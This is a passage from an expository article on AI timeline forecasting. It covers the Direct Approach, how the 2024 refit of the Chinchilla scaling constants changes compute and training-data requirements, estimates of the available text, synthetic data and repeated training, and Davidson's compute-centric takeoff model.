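One estimate of the slowdown comes from an online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which Liu converts to 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. Under the 2022 constants, an ideal judge would have gained 0.14 per token from a model trained with GPT-4's estimated compute, so the slowdown is a factor of between 5 and 14. This figure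 is rough because the game used several different bots, and its players were members of the public who could ask questions, rather than trained experts reading a finished text. Experts would presumably be quicker, which would make the factor even lower.

### From a paper to a training run

Epoch AI takes scientific work as the task, because software that automated science would very likely be transformative. A scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages of 500 words, at 0.75 words per token). For a model whose papers a human judge could just barely identify by the last page, with a slowdown of 53, the calculation is:

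1. The reducible loss must be 53 × 1.758 / 5,600 = 0.0166.
2. In a compute-optimal run, the size term and the data term share this loss in the proportion β to α. With the 2024 refit, that means 0.0085 for the size term and 0.0081 for the data term.
3. Solving A/N^α = 0.0085 gives 4.6 × 10^13 parameters, and solving B/D^β = 0.0081 gives 6.2 × 10^14 tokens.
4. Training compute is 6ND, or 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

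The Direct Approach calculates the model size, which comes out at about a seventh of the size Cotra assumed based on the brain.

In 2023, however, the refit did not exist, and Epoch AI used the constants from the Chinchilla paper:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, as printed | 8.3 × 10^13 | 4.2 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| 2022 paper, unrounded | 8.7 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^31 |
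| 2024 refit | 4.6 × 10^13 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^29 |

Correcting the fit lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 120, or about 70 if the comparison starts from the unrounded constants. Nearly all of the difference comes from the amount of data, since the two fits give model sizes within a factor of two of each other. The old exponent for data was too low, so the data term shrank too slowly and the formula required an enormous amount of text. The error was small enough to overlook at Chinchilla's own scale, but it grows with extrapolation, and the forecast has to extrapolate many orders of magnitude further because the target loss is so close to the irreducible loss.

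Even the refit does not give a very stable estimate. When Besiroglu and colleagues include the five runs they otherwise exclude, their constants give only about 10^28 FLOP, although the standard error of B is then about five times B.

When Besiroglu and colleagues announced the refit, they listed Epoch AI's own upper bound among the results that had relied on the faulty constants, and warned that many such results might need revising. The change can reverse a forecast's conclusion. Using the 2022 constants, a slowdown of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write convincing papers would cost 200 years of world GDP, and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. With the refit, the same assumptions give about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or a little under one year of world GDP at Liu's price for compute. That is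 still unaffordable, but ordinary progress in hardware and algorithms could close the gap within a few years, which largely removes Liu's reason for ruling out such a model.

Because the loss falls slowly with compute, the requirement is extremely sensitive to k-performance and the slowdown factor. Doubling k-performance takes 88 times the compute with the unrounded 2022 constants and 49 times with the refit, while Liu's rule of thumb is 100. A judge who is twice as quick halves the slowdown, which raises the requirement as much as doubling the length of the task. With a slowdown of 10 instead of 53, the refit's requirement for a 5,600-token paper rises from 1.7 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which more than cancels the reduction from correcting the constants.

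The refit also changes any slowdown factor estimated from a game like Liu's. It lowers the reducible loss of a model with GPT-4's compute from 0.14 to 0.08, so the same guesses imply a slowdown of 3 to 8 instead of 5 to 14. A smaller slowdown raises the compute requirement, which offsets part of the reduction from the refit.

Epoch AI's description of its model also gives the constant A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), an explanation of the Direct Approach by the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the original constants for its runs of Epoch AI's notebook, with A at 406 and a standard error of 25. Epoch AI gives the same standard error beside 306, so the lower number is probably a misprint. If the forecasting model did use 306, its compute requirement for the paper would be too low by a factor of 2.3, a small error compared with the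 others.

### Why the 2020 formula would not have worked

The method depends on knowing the floor of the loss, which is set by the unpredictability of the text. Only the loss above that floor, which comes from the model's shortcomings, helps a judge tell the model's text from human text. Kaplan and colleagues' equations are power laws without a floor, so a forecaster who used them could not separate the two.

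Treating the whole loss as divergence gives absurd results. An ideal judge would recognise a model with a loss of 2 in less than one token. To get the total loss down to 0.0166, the model would have to give the right next token a typical probability of 98 percent. Human writers are not that predictable, so even a perfect imitation of a person would not reach that loss. Going from a loss of 2 to 0.0166 would also take more than 10^41 times as much compute, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for compute.

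The forecaster also cannot use the floor from a later paper. The 2020 equation predicts a total loss of 0.90 for Cotra's run, far below the refit's floor, so subtracting that floor would give a negative divergence, which is impossible.

The Direct Approach therefore has no earlier version based on the 2020 law to compare it with. To measure the effect of the revision, a forecaster has to keep the Chinchilla formula for the loss and change only the split between parameters and data. Reaching the same target then takes more compute with the Kaplan split.

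### In what sense the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as a soft upper bound for two reasons. First, imitating an expert well enough to fool another expert should be harder than matching the expert's ability. The best Go programs, for example, play better than any human but are easy to recognise by their style. Second, developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than training on ever more text. In a largely favourable review, *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) recommended stating more clearly that the result is an upper bound. He read the report as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which holds if the scaling laws continue and the simplifying assumptions cause little error.

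The bound assumes that a model is competent if its work cannot be distinguished from human work. Barnett argues that a judge could use any defects in the model's work to tell the two apart, so if no judge can, the work has no defects. This is convincing for an ideal judge, but the slowdown factor weakens it. In the example above, a human reader is supposed to remain unsure until the end of the paper whether a model wrote it. An ideal judge would by then have gathered 5,600 × 0.0166 = 93 units of evidence, enough for odds of about 10^40 to 1 that a machine wrote it. The paper passes only because people overlook nearly all of this evidence, and some of what they overlook could be mistakes that matter. Requiring the paper to pass an ideal judge would raise the compute to about 10^39 FLOP with the refit, and to more than 10^42 with the 2022 constants. A defender could reply that human reviewers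 also miss mistakes in human papers, and science progresses anyway. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about how much error science tolerates, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

Barnett grants that research involves more than writing, since scientists also propose hypotheses, design experiments and collect data. He answers that if papers are of high quality and not fraudulent, the process that produced them presumably included all those steps. But the test covers only the text, and a model might write a statistically perfect description of an experiment nobody had run. When readers of the post raised this, Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well. He said that the method was mainly meant to predict when language models could reason reliably over long texts, and that he had assumed, without defending it, that transformative AI would follow.

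One of those readers objected that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model that matched the existing literature might only repeat what scientists already know. Barnett thought this was a good point, but answered that language models such as GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, which suggests that they learn the abilities needed to produce a text as well as its surface features. Sempere similarly worried about the assumption of ergodicity, since texts with new discoveries may not follow the statistics of earlier texts.

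The scaling law describes text from the internet, and scientific text may follow a different one. Barnett accepted this criticism too, and said he would use measurements on scientific text if he had any. Epoch AI says it took the mismatch into account when choosing its inputs, but the inputs contain no separate term for it. The mismatch could raise the estimate if scientific writing is harder to learn than the average web page, or lower it if developers can save compute by concentrating on scientific writing. The average loss also doesn't show which kinds of text a model has improved on, so it could fall because the model got better at predicting, for example, advertisements.

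The forecast also relies on a long extrapolation, because its target of 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP is more than five orders of magnitude above the compute used to train Chinchilla. Barnett replies that Cotra's forecast also extrapolates scaling laws this far, which is true but doesn't make either forecast more reliable. Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from this extrapolation. He also noted that a formula with so many adjustable constants can fit past data well without being right.

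The target loss is also within the margin of error of E, the irreducible loss. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, nearly twice the reducible loss of 0.0166 that the model has to reach, and the old and new estimates of E differ by 0.12. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from a very large model's measured loss alone whether it had reached the target.

A deeper problem is that E may not be the entropy of text. A critic of the post argued that E is only the limit for one network design with one training method. Barnett replied that E and the entropy should be equal for a sufficiently flexible class of models, but conceded that this may not hold for real networks, which can process only a limited length of text at once. Liu compared the Chinchilla value, 0.54 bits per character, with other estimates of the entropy of English from guessing games and file compression, most of which are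 around 0.8. Most of these estimates are upper limits, so they neither contradict the Chinchilla value nor confirm it. If the true entropy were more than 0.0166 below E, no amount of compute would bring a model of this kind to the target, and the supposed upper bound would not hold.

Sempere was also irritated by the slowdown factor, since judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it and speed up. He thought real judges were more likely to misread some of the evidence, mistaking a sign of a machine for a sign of a person. He also described models whose output is nearly perfect apart from a rare giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. A judge learns almost nothing from such a model until the giveaway appears and settles the question, so an average per token describes the judge's progress poorly. Still, he considered the assumptions reasonable on the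 whole and expected most of them to introduce little error.

Barnett thought it most likely that the framework would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He defended it as an improvement on Cotra's because it has fewer free parameters and because researchers can test it on tasks that are not transformative. For example, they could calculate the compute needed for human-level chess or Go and compare the result with what the first successful programs used. An experiment on the slowdown factor could also remove several orders of magnitude of uncertainty, whereas it is hard to think of one that would do the same for Cotra's anchors.

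### Epoch AI's inputs

For its forecast, Epoch AI replaces the single values in the example with probability distributions:

| Input | Central value | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 306 (probably meant as 406) | standard deviation 25 |
| B | 411 | standard deviation 25 |
| α | 0.34 | standard deviation 0.05 |
| β | 0.28 | standard deviation 0.05 |
| K-performance required | about 21,000 tokens | 80% interval 2,000 to 222,000 |
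| Slowdown factor | 53.1 | 70% interval 9.84 to 290 |

The last two come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The median required k-performance is nearly four papers long, which is higher than the example assumed. At these medians, the 2022 constants as printed give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP, and the refit gives 3 × 10^32. The correction now lowers the requirement by a factor of 400, because the target loss is even closer to the floor.

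The resulting distribution is very wide, and the uncertainty in β alone accounts for much of the width. For the 5,600-token paper, raising β by one standard deviation lowers the requirement to 6 × 10^28 FLOP, and lowering β by one standard deviation raises it to 8 × 10^34. Part of this width is probably artificial, because Epoch AI's description suggests that it draws each constant separately, which would include many combinations that don't fit the original training runs. Constants that fit those runs tend to move together, and in the refit a higher β came with a much higher B. If β falls to 0.23 while B stays at 411, the formula gives Chinchilla a data term of 0.66, four times what the printed constants give.

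Some of the distribution also falls on amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. Cotra dealt with this by cutting off the low end. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to avoid a sudden jump in probability at 10^25 FLOP, because the failure of a run of that size is also evidence against a requirement only slightly higher. They treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow, and updated on the years when it did not happen. In Epoch AI's version, these are eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two with runs of 10^23 and one with a run of 10^25.

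In July 2023 Epoch AI made a further adjustment to bring the upper bound closer to a central estimate. For any requirement above 10^25 FLOP, it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above that point by five-sevenths, so 10^32 becomes 10^30 and 10^39 becomes 10^35. Epoch AI argues that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as AI continues to rely on deep learning models that predict one token after another. It does not derive the fraction, which is a judgment about how much harder imitation is than competence.

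The adjustment also reduces the effect of the refit. In the 5,600-token example, it lowers the requirement from 2.1 × 10^31 to 3.3 × 10^29 FLOP with the printed constants, and from 1.7 × 10^29 to about 10^28 FLOP with the refit. The two estimates then differ by a factor of about 30 instead of 120.

### The forecast dates

Epoch AI caps each of the trends it projects. It limits spending on the largest training run to a share of world output, with an 80 percent interval of 0.0137 to 1.46 percent. It caps gains from specialised hardware at a factor of 250, and algorithmic gains at a limit with a median of about five orders of magnitude.

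The published results have changed several times:

| Version | 10% by | 50% by | Probability by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 2026 | between 2030 and 2050 | 29% | 69% | 79% |
| As described in May 2024 | 2025 | 2033 | – | – | 79% |
| Epoch AI's page as it now stands | 2025 | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

The first row comes from *timelines-direct-approach*, Epoch AI's code repository for the model, and the second from Convergence Analysis. Epoch AI presents these as the predictions of a model that extends past trends, not as its authors' overall view.

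Epoch AI explains some of the revisions in its change log. In July 2023 it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision. In October it decided to follow all significant training runs, not only the very largest, and changed its range for expected annual growth in spending from 34–91 percent to 146–246 percent. (Epoch AI puts past growth at 26 to 151 percent, so the new figures may be percentages of the previous year's spending, which would mean growth of 46 to 146 percent.) In January 2024 it stopped scaling the probabilities to add up to 100 percent by the end of the century. The log contains no explanation for the move from 2033 to 2029. The page still lists the 2022 constants, so the 2024 refit does not appear to be the reason.

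Before Epoch AI built this model, a reader of Barnett's post entered his central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP into Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, which represents the economic causes behind investment and research instead of extending trend lines. The projected dates ranged from 2029 to 2044, or from 2027 to 2033 assuming a higher return on software research.

Convergence Analysis tested how changes to the two inputs from the staff poll would move the median of 2033. Raising the required k-performance tenfold moved it to 2057. Narrowing the 80 percent interval for the slowdown factor from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved it to 2039, and a judge only two to five times slower than the ideal one moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model is already built on the assumption that a run of 10^25 FLOP was not enough, which leaves little room for earlier dates.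 The 2076 result deserves some attention because the guesses in "Human or Not?" imply a slowdown of 3 to 8 if the refit is correct.

The same group also calculated what the refit does to the dates. The interactive model did not let users change the scaling law, so they ran Epoch AI's Python notebook with both sets of constants:

| Result | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
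| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

The hundredfold fall in the requirement matches the worked example. Convergence Analysis cautions that some assumptions differ between the notebook and the interactive model, as the much later dates show, and that these results are not an update of Epoch AI's forecast. The group was worried by the direction of the change, because many researchers had relied on the 2022 constants and might therefore expect transformative AI later than the data support.

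A hundredfold reduction shifts the notebook's median by ten years, probably because that median falls in the 2040s and 2050s, when spending has reached its limit and effective compute grows slowly. The published forecast has its median around 2030, when effective compute is still growing quickly. In that forecast, the five-sevenths adjustment would reduce the factor of 100 to 27, which developers would cover in less than a year and a half at the recent pace of about 11-fold a year.

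## How much training data the revised law demands, and whether it exists

A forecast based on the Chinchilla rule depends on the supply of text as well as compute. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were already a large part of what DeepMind had collected. The sampling rates that Hoffmann and colleagues list imply a collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens, and the training run went through the collection's main web portion 1.24 times.

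In July 2022 nostalgebraist drew attention to this problem in a popular essay, *chinchilla's wild implications*. Its argument starts from the fitted loss formula, which gives Gopher a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251 with the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper. Making Gopher infinitely large would lower its loss by only 0.052, while more text could lower it by nearly five times as much. But nostalgebraist estimated that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text existed. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 160 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-3.

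Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the essay relied on the faulty constants from 2022. Under the refit, most of Gopher's reducible loss still comes from a lack of data, so the diagnosis holds. The correction matters much more for larger models. The Chinchilla paper's three methods give different estimates of how much text a model with 10 trillion parameters needs: 216 trillion tokens from the training curves, 292 trillion from comparisons at equal compute budgets, and 1,426 trillion from the formula. The refitted formula gives 144 trillion, so the original formula overestimated the need for text about tenfold at this size.

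### Nardo's exhaustion dates

In September 2022 Nardo calculated when developers would use up the 3.2 trillion tokens. The trends Nardo had fitted to 45 language models fell between the two scaling rules. Nardo first extended these trends, then repeated the calculation assuming that total compute kept growing at the same rate but developers switched to the 2022 formula. The other two rows in the table apply the same method to the Kaplan rule and to a constant 20 tokens per parameter.

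| Policy | Parameters per year | Tokens per year | 3.2 trillion tokens reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | × 4.1 | × 1.7 | around the end of 2028 |
| Trend of the 45 models | × 3.0 | × 2.3 | May 2025 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | × 2.6 | × 2.6 | May 2024 |
| 2022 formula | × 2.4 | × 2.8 | December 2023 |

Once the text runs out, additional compute can only go into larger models. Parameters would then grow 6.8-fold a year, as fast as compute. From December 2023 to the spring of 2025, models would therefore grow faster under the revised rule than under the old trend, although the rule usually implies slower growth. Nardo was more confident of this point than of any other in the essay.

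Developers passed 3.2 trillion tokens at about the predicted time, but they did not run out of data. Epoch AI's paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) lists three models from 2023 trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens each, including Google's PaLM 2. DBRX, with 12 trillion, and Meta's Llama 3, with 15 trillion, followed in 2024. Nardo's trend for the 2022 formula would not have reached 15 trillion until mid-2025, and the old trend would not have reached it until 2027. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

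Nardo was right that datasets would grow faster after the revision, and they grew even faster than Nardo expected. But both essays underestimated the supply of text, since the 3.2 trillion tokens they treated as a ceiling were a small fraction of the text on the web.

### Estimates of the stock of text

In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues made separate estimates for high-quality text and text of any kind. High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages, which have passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They expected developers to use it up before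 2026, and almost certainly before 2027.

At 1.4 tokens per word, 9 trillion words are about 13 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training set exceeded that in 2024, and Qwen3's exceeded the top of the range, about 24 trillion tokens. The prediction came true early in a narrow sense, but there was no visible halt. Better filtering probably explains part of this, because it makes some ordinary web text usable for training. The 2022 paper had listed better filtering among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

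The estimate for text of any kind ranged from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues thought a single rich company such as Google could probably obtain 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort over several years to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings. On these estimates, language data would run out some time between 2030 and 2050.

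The 2024 version estimates that Common Crawl, the public archive from which most web datasets come, contains 130 trillion tokens, the indexed web 510 trillion, and the whole web, much of which is on closed platforms, 3,100 trillion. After adjusting the indexed web for quality and the possibility of reusing good text, the paper estimates an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

To date the exhaustion of this stock, the paper gives equal weight to two projections of demand. One continues the past growth of datasets, and the other calculates the data from projected compute with the Chinchilla rule:

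D = √(20 × C / 6)

The paper's median date for using the full stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run would then take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, the date comes about a year earlier. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the effective stock. If datasets grew 2.6-fold a year from 2025, the rate in Nardo's compute trend, they would reach the full stock in about two and a half years, which is fairly close to the paper's median.

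### What the forecasts need

The next table compares the stock of data with the amount the forecasts require. It counts each of Cotra's data points as one token, which is reasonable only for her shortest horizons.

| Forecast | Trillions of tokens | Multiple of the indexed web |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's central model, 2020 data relation | 650 | 1.3 |
| The same, 20 tokens per parameter | 6,000 | 12 |
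| Direct Approach, 5,600-token paper, 2022 constants | 22,000–42,000 | 43–82 |
| The same, 2024 refit | 620 | 1.2 |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's median k-performance, 2024 refit | 23,000 | 45 |

Before the revision, Cotra's central model needed slightly more text than the indexed web contains. Afterwards, it needed about twice as much as the whole web contains. Her stated medians correspond to only about 100 trillion data points, which would fit within Common Crawl. For the Direct Approach, the important change came in 2024, when a refit corrected the original constants and cut the text needed to produce a convincing paper from at least seven times the whole web to about the size of the indexed web. This correction improved the forecast's feasibility more than any plausible discovery of new text could have.

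For most of Cotra's anchors, the size of the web hardly matters. The medium-horizon case already required 2.1 × 10^19 subjective seconds of experience in 2020. At about five tokens per second, that is 10^20 tokens, some 30,000 times all the text on the web. Nobody could collect that much experience from people, so the model would have to produce it by practising in simulated environments. Good environments and ways to score the results could run short instead.

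Dewey came to a similar conclusion in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. He expected simulation to add little to the compute needed for training, since running a simulated environment takes little compute compared with running the model. Self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself, takes more because the copies need compute too. In either case, he noted, people could label or supervise only a tiny fraction of the data directly.

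The Direct Approach cannot avoid the question in this way. It defines its target by how well a model predicts human writing, and a model learns to do that mainly from human writing.

### What a cap on data does to the compute requirement

If a developer runs out of text, the data term in the Chinchilla formula stays where it is, however large the model becomes. With 3.2 trillion tokens and the refitted constants, it is

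2085.43 / (3.2 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.056

Any model trained once on this text must therefore have a reducible loss above 0.056. In the k-performance calculation with a slowdown factor of 53, a reader would then need at most 53 × 1.758 / 0.056, or about 1,700 tokens (roughly two and a half pages), to identify the model's writing. If nostalgebraist's estimate of the stock is right, no amount of compute would produce a model that could write a convincing 5,600-token paper.

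To write such a paper, a model needs a reducible loss of 0.0166. A data term of 0.0166 corresponds to 86 trillion tokens, so this is the least text that could ever be enough, and even then the model would have to be infinitely large. The compute-optimal amount is 620 trillion. Between the two, a developer can make up for missing text with a larger model:

| Available text (tokens) | Lowest possible reducible loss | Longest convincing text (tokens) | Compute for a 5,600-token paper |
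|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 trillion (2022 estimate) | 0.056 | 1,700 | unreachable |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 0.032 | 3,000 | unreachable |
| 130 trillion (Common Crawl) | 0.014 | 6,500 | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 400 trillion (effective stock) | 0.0095 | 9,800 | 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| No limit | 0 | no limit | 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP |

The data shortage raises the compute requirement by less than a tenth if training can use the effective stock. If only Common Crawl is available, the requirement rises ninefold, because the model has to be about 40 times as large as the compute-optimal one.

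The same pattern holds for any target loss. With the refitted exponents, a developer who has half the compute-optimal amount of text needs 26 percent more compute. With a quarter of the text, the increase is 4.3-fold. The limit is at

(α / (α + β))^(1/β) = 0.14

or about a seventh of the compute-optimal amount. Below that, the target is out of reach. A moderate shortage is therefore cheap to overcome, but the cost rises steeply as the limit approaches.

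When a forecast fixes the model's size, the effect of the revision depends on whether developers can use a larger model to make up for missing text. If so, they could match the reducible loss of Cotra's 2020 run, 0.012, with 400 trillion tokens by making the model 3.4 times as large, at about twice the compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, however, her run would reach a reducible loss of 0.008. No model could match that on 400 trillion tokens, because the data term alone is 0.0095. The revision would then turn a forecast that developers could meet with the available text into one that they could not.

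These limits are only as reliable as the constants. With the 2022 constants as printed, 3.2 trillion tokens would leave a reducible loss of at least 0.129, and a convincing paper would require at least 4,900 trillion tokens, more than the whole web contains. A forecaster who accounted for the supply of text in 2023 could easily have concluded that scaling language models would never reach the Direct Approach's target. Under the refit, the supply of text no longer rules out a single convincing paper. But even with all 3,100 trillion tokens on the web and unlimited compute, the refit gives a limit of about 20,700 tokens, slightly below Epoch AI's median requirement of about 21,000.

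The formula also covers only text that a model sees once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model in their analysis on less than one pass through the data and left training on repeated data to later work.

### Repeating the text

Developers who run short of text can train the model on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes through the same text lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. Each pass after that helped less. According to the curve they fitted, even endless repetition lowers the loss at most as much as a single pass through about 16 times as much unique text.

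Repetition would make nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens equivalent to 52 trillion, still below the 86 trillion that a convincing paper requires. Four passes through Common Crawl would be worth about 480 trillion tokens, enough to remove nearly all of the ninefold increase in compute. But much of Common Crawl is poor quality, and filtering it would leave fewer tokens to repeat. Repetition also cannot extend the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens by the full factor, because Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for some repetition.

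### More compute for the same text

Because compute grows much faster than the supply of text, researchers have also begun studying how best to train on a fixed dataset when compute is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues experimented with only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually made the results worse, because the models overfitted. Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual prevented this, so the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the combined method could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

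Running the finished system need not take as much compute as running the whole group of models. Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate the group, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the group's size.

If a fivefold saving also held at the scale of the forecasts, the minimum for a convincing paper would fall from 86 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion, close to what Meta used for Llama 3. This extrapolates very far from an experiment with 200 million tokens, and the minimum still assumes unlimited compute. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that the data term in the Chinchilla formula is a fixed property of the text. The term partly reflects how developers trained their models when fresh text was easy to obtain.

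### Synthetic data

Models can also write new training text. One commenter on Nardo's essay predicted in 2022 that developers would get around the limit this way if they evaluated the text before using it. Models can generate enough of it. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

The evidence they review on the quality of synthetic data is mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, and the returns can diminish or turn negative. Mixing generated text with human text reduces the damage. The successes are mostly in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely from self-play, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic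 examples alone. Developers of general language models have since used synthetic data on a larger scale. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic textbooks, questions and code, as well as text that another model extracted from documents.

Synthetic data checked for correctness could make a model good at research without bringing its loss on human text down to 0.0166, the target in the Direct Approach. A proof checker, for example, can verify that a proof is correct, but not how likely a human mathematician would be to write it that way. A shortage of human text would therefore not by itself rule out transformative AI.

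### Other media and private text

Images and video seem less promising as a replacement. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that too little of either exists to prevent a shortage, though they cite experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which training on an equal mix of text and some other kinds of data improved results on both. Scientific databases are much larger. A 2015 forecast estimated that genomics would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes of data a year by 2025, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from it.

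Private text is closer to what language models already use. Social media platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows quickly. It would also seriously violate users' privacy. Several competing companies control the data, so no single developer is likely to obtain it all.

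AI developers could in principle pay people to write more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, comparable to the text in Common Crawl. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. For general training text, that money would be better spent on a larger model or another pass through the existing data, although paying for new writing can make sense for small amounts of specialised material.

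## How much compute the revision saved, counted as algorithmic progress

When the scaling law changes, a forecaster can either recalculate the compute requirement, as in the fixed-size and fixed-performance forecasts, or leave it unchanged and treat the revision as algorithmic progress that gets more performance from each FLOP. Davidson (2023) takes the second approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It extends Cotra's forecast to estimate how many years will pass between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

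### A target that stays fixed

Davidson's estimate is that AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks, which he calls AGI, would take 10^36 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020. AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32. Neither number changes afterwards. What grows is the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

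The software multiplier is 1 in 2020 and rises with every gain in efficiency, whether the gain comes from a better optimizer, network design or split between parameters and data.

In the rest of the model, AI that can already do some of the work speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so the rest is automated sooner. Davidson uses Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, but his median date for full automation is 2043, while he puts hers at 2053. His is earlier mainly because of this feedback and because he expects spending on training to grow faster.

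The requirement is based on an estimate from before the revision. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, he took Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI and multiplied it by ten, to 10^36, because AGI is harder. He did not rework her data relation, so his figure leaves out the roughly ninefold increase that the Chinchilla rule implies for a brain-sized model. In one place he supposes that a model ten times as big might need 100 times the training compute, which is in line with the new rule (Cotra's relation gives 63). But he uses this to estimate the distance between partial and full automation, not to revise the 10^36.

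Davidson assumes that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and he doesn't count scaling laws separately. He calls this rate conservative, since measurements in particular fields mostly showed a doubling every one to two years, and says that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. At his rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.7 in two years, which is about what the revision alone would have saved on the largest models of its time.

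### The saving on GPT-3 and PaLM

To calculate the saving, we compare the compute used to train a model with the least compute that would have reached the same reducible loss, according to the 2024 refit (Epoch AI's correction of the Chinchilla formula). For GPT-3, the reducible loss is 0.191. The compute-optimal run with that loss has 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, and takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of the 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 used.

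PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, is the most expensive model in the comparison. Google probably trained it before the new rule was known.

| Model | Parameters and tokens as trained | Cheapest run with the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 41 billion, 780 billion | 1.6 × |
| PaLM | 540 billion, 780 billion | 116 billion, 2.1 trillion | 1.7 × |
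| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 47 billion, 890 billion | 2.0 × |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 51 billion, 950 billion | 2.9 × |

These are modest savings for models that were four to ten times too large. Near the best split, the loss hardly changes when a developer moves some compute from data to parameters, because what the data term gains, the size term nearly gives back. A developer has to be far off before the mistake becomes expensive. (The table counts training compute only, not the lower cost of running a smaller model.)

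Nardo calculated a much larger saving for PaLM in 2022. He estimated that a model with 45 billion parameters and 1.75 trillion tokens would match PaLM's loss with 25.1 percent of the compute, a saving of about 4 times, which meant that about $9 million of PaLM's estimated $12 million training cost had been wasted. But he gave PaLM 585 billion training tokens, where Google's paper on the model reports 780 billion, and he used the 2022 constants because the refit did not exist yet. Correcting the token count lowers the saving to 3.6 times. Using the refit constants as well lowers it to 1.7 times, so the faulty fit accounts for most of the difference. That fit overstated how much PaLM's loss suffered from too little data, and therefore how much compute could be saved by training on more.

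### Why the saving grows with scale

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules recommend about the same model size at 10^19 FLOP, so someone training at that scale would have gained nothing from the revision. Their recommendations differ more and more as compute increases beyond that point.

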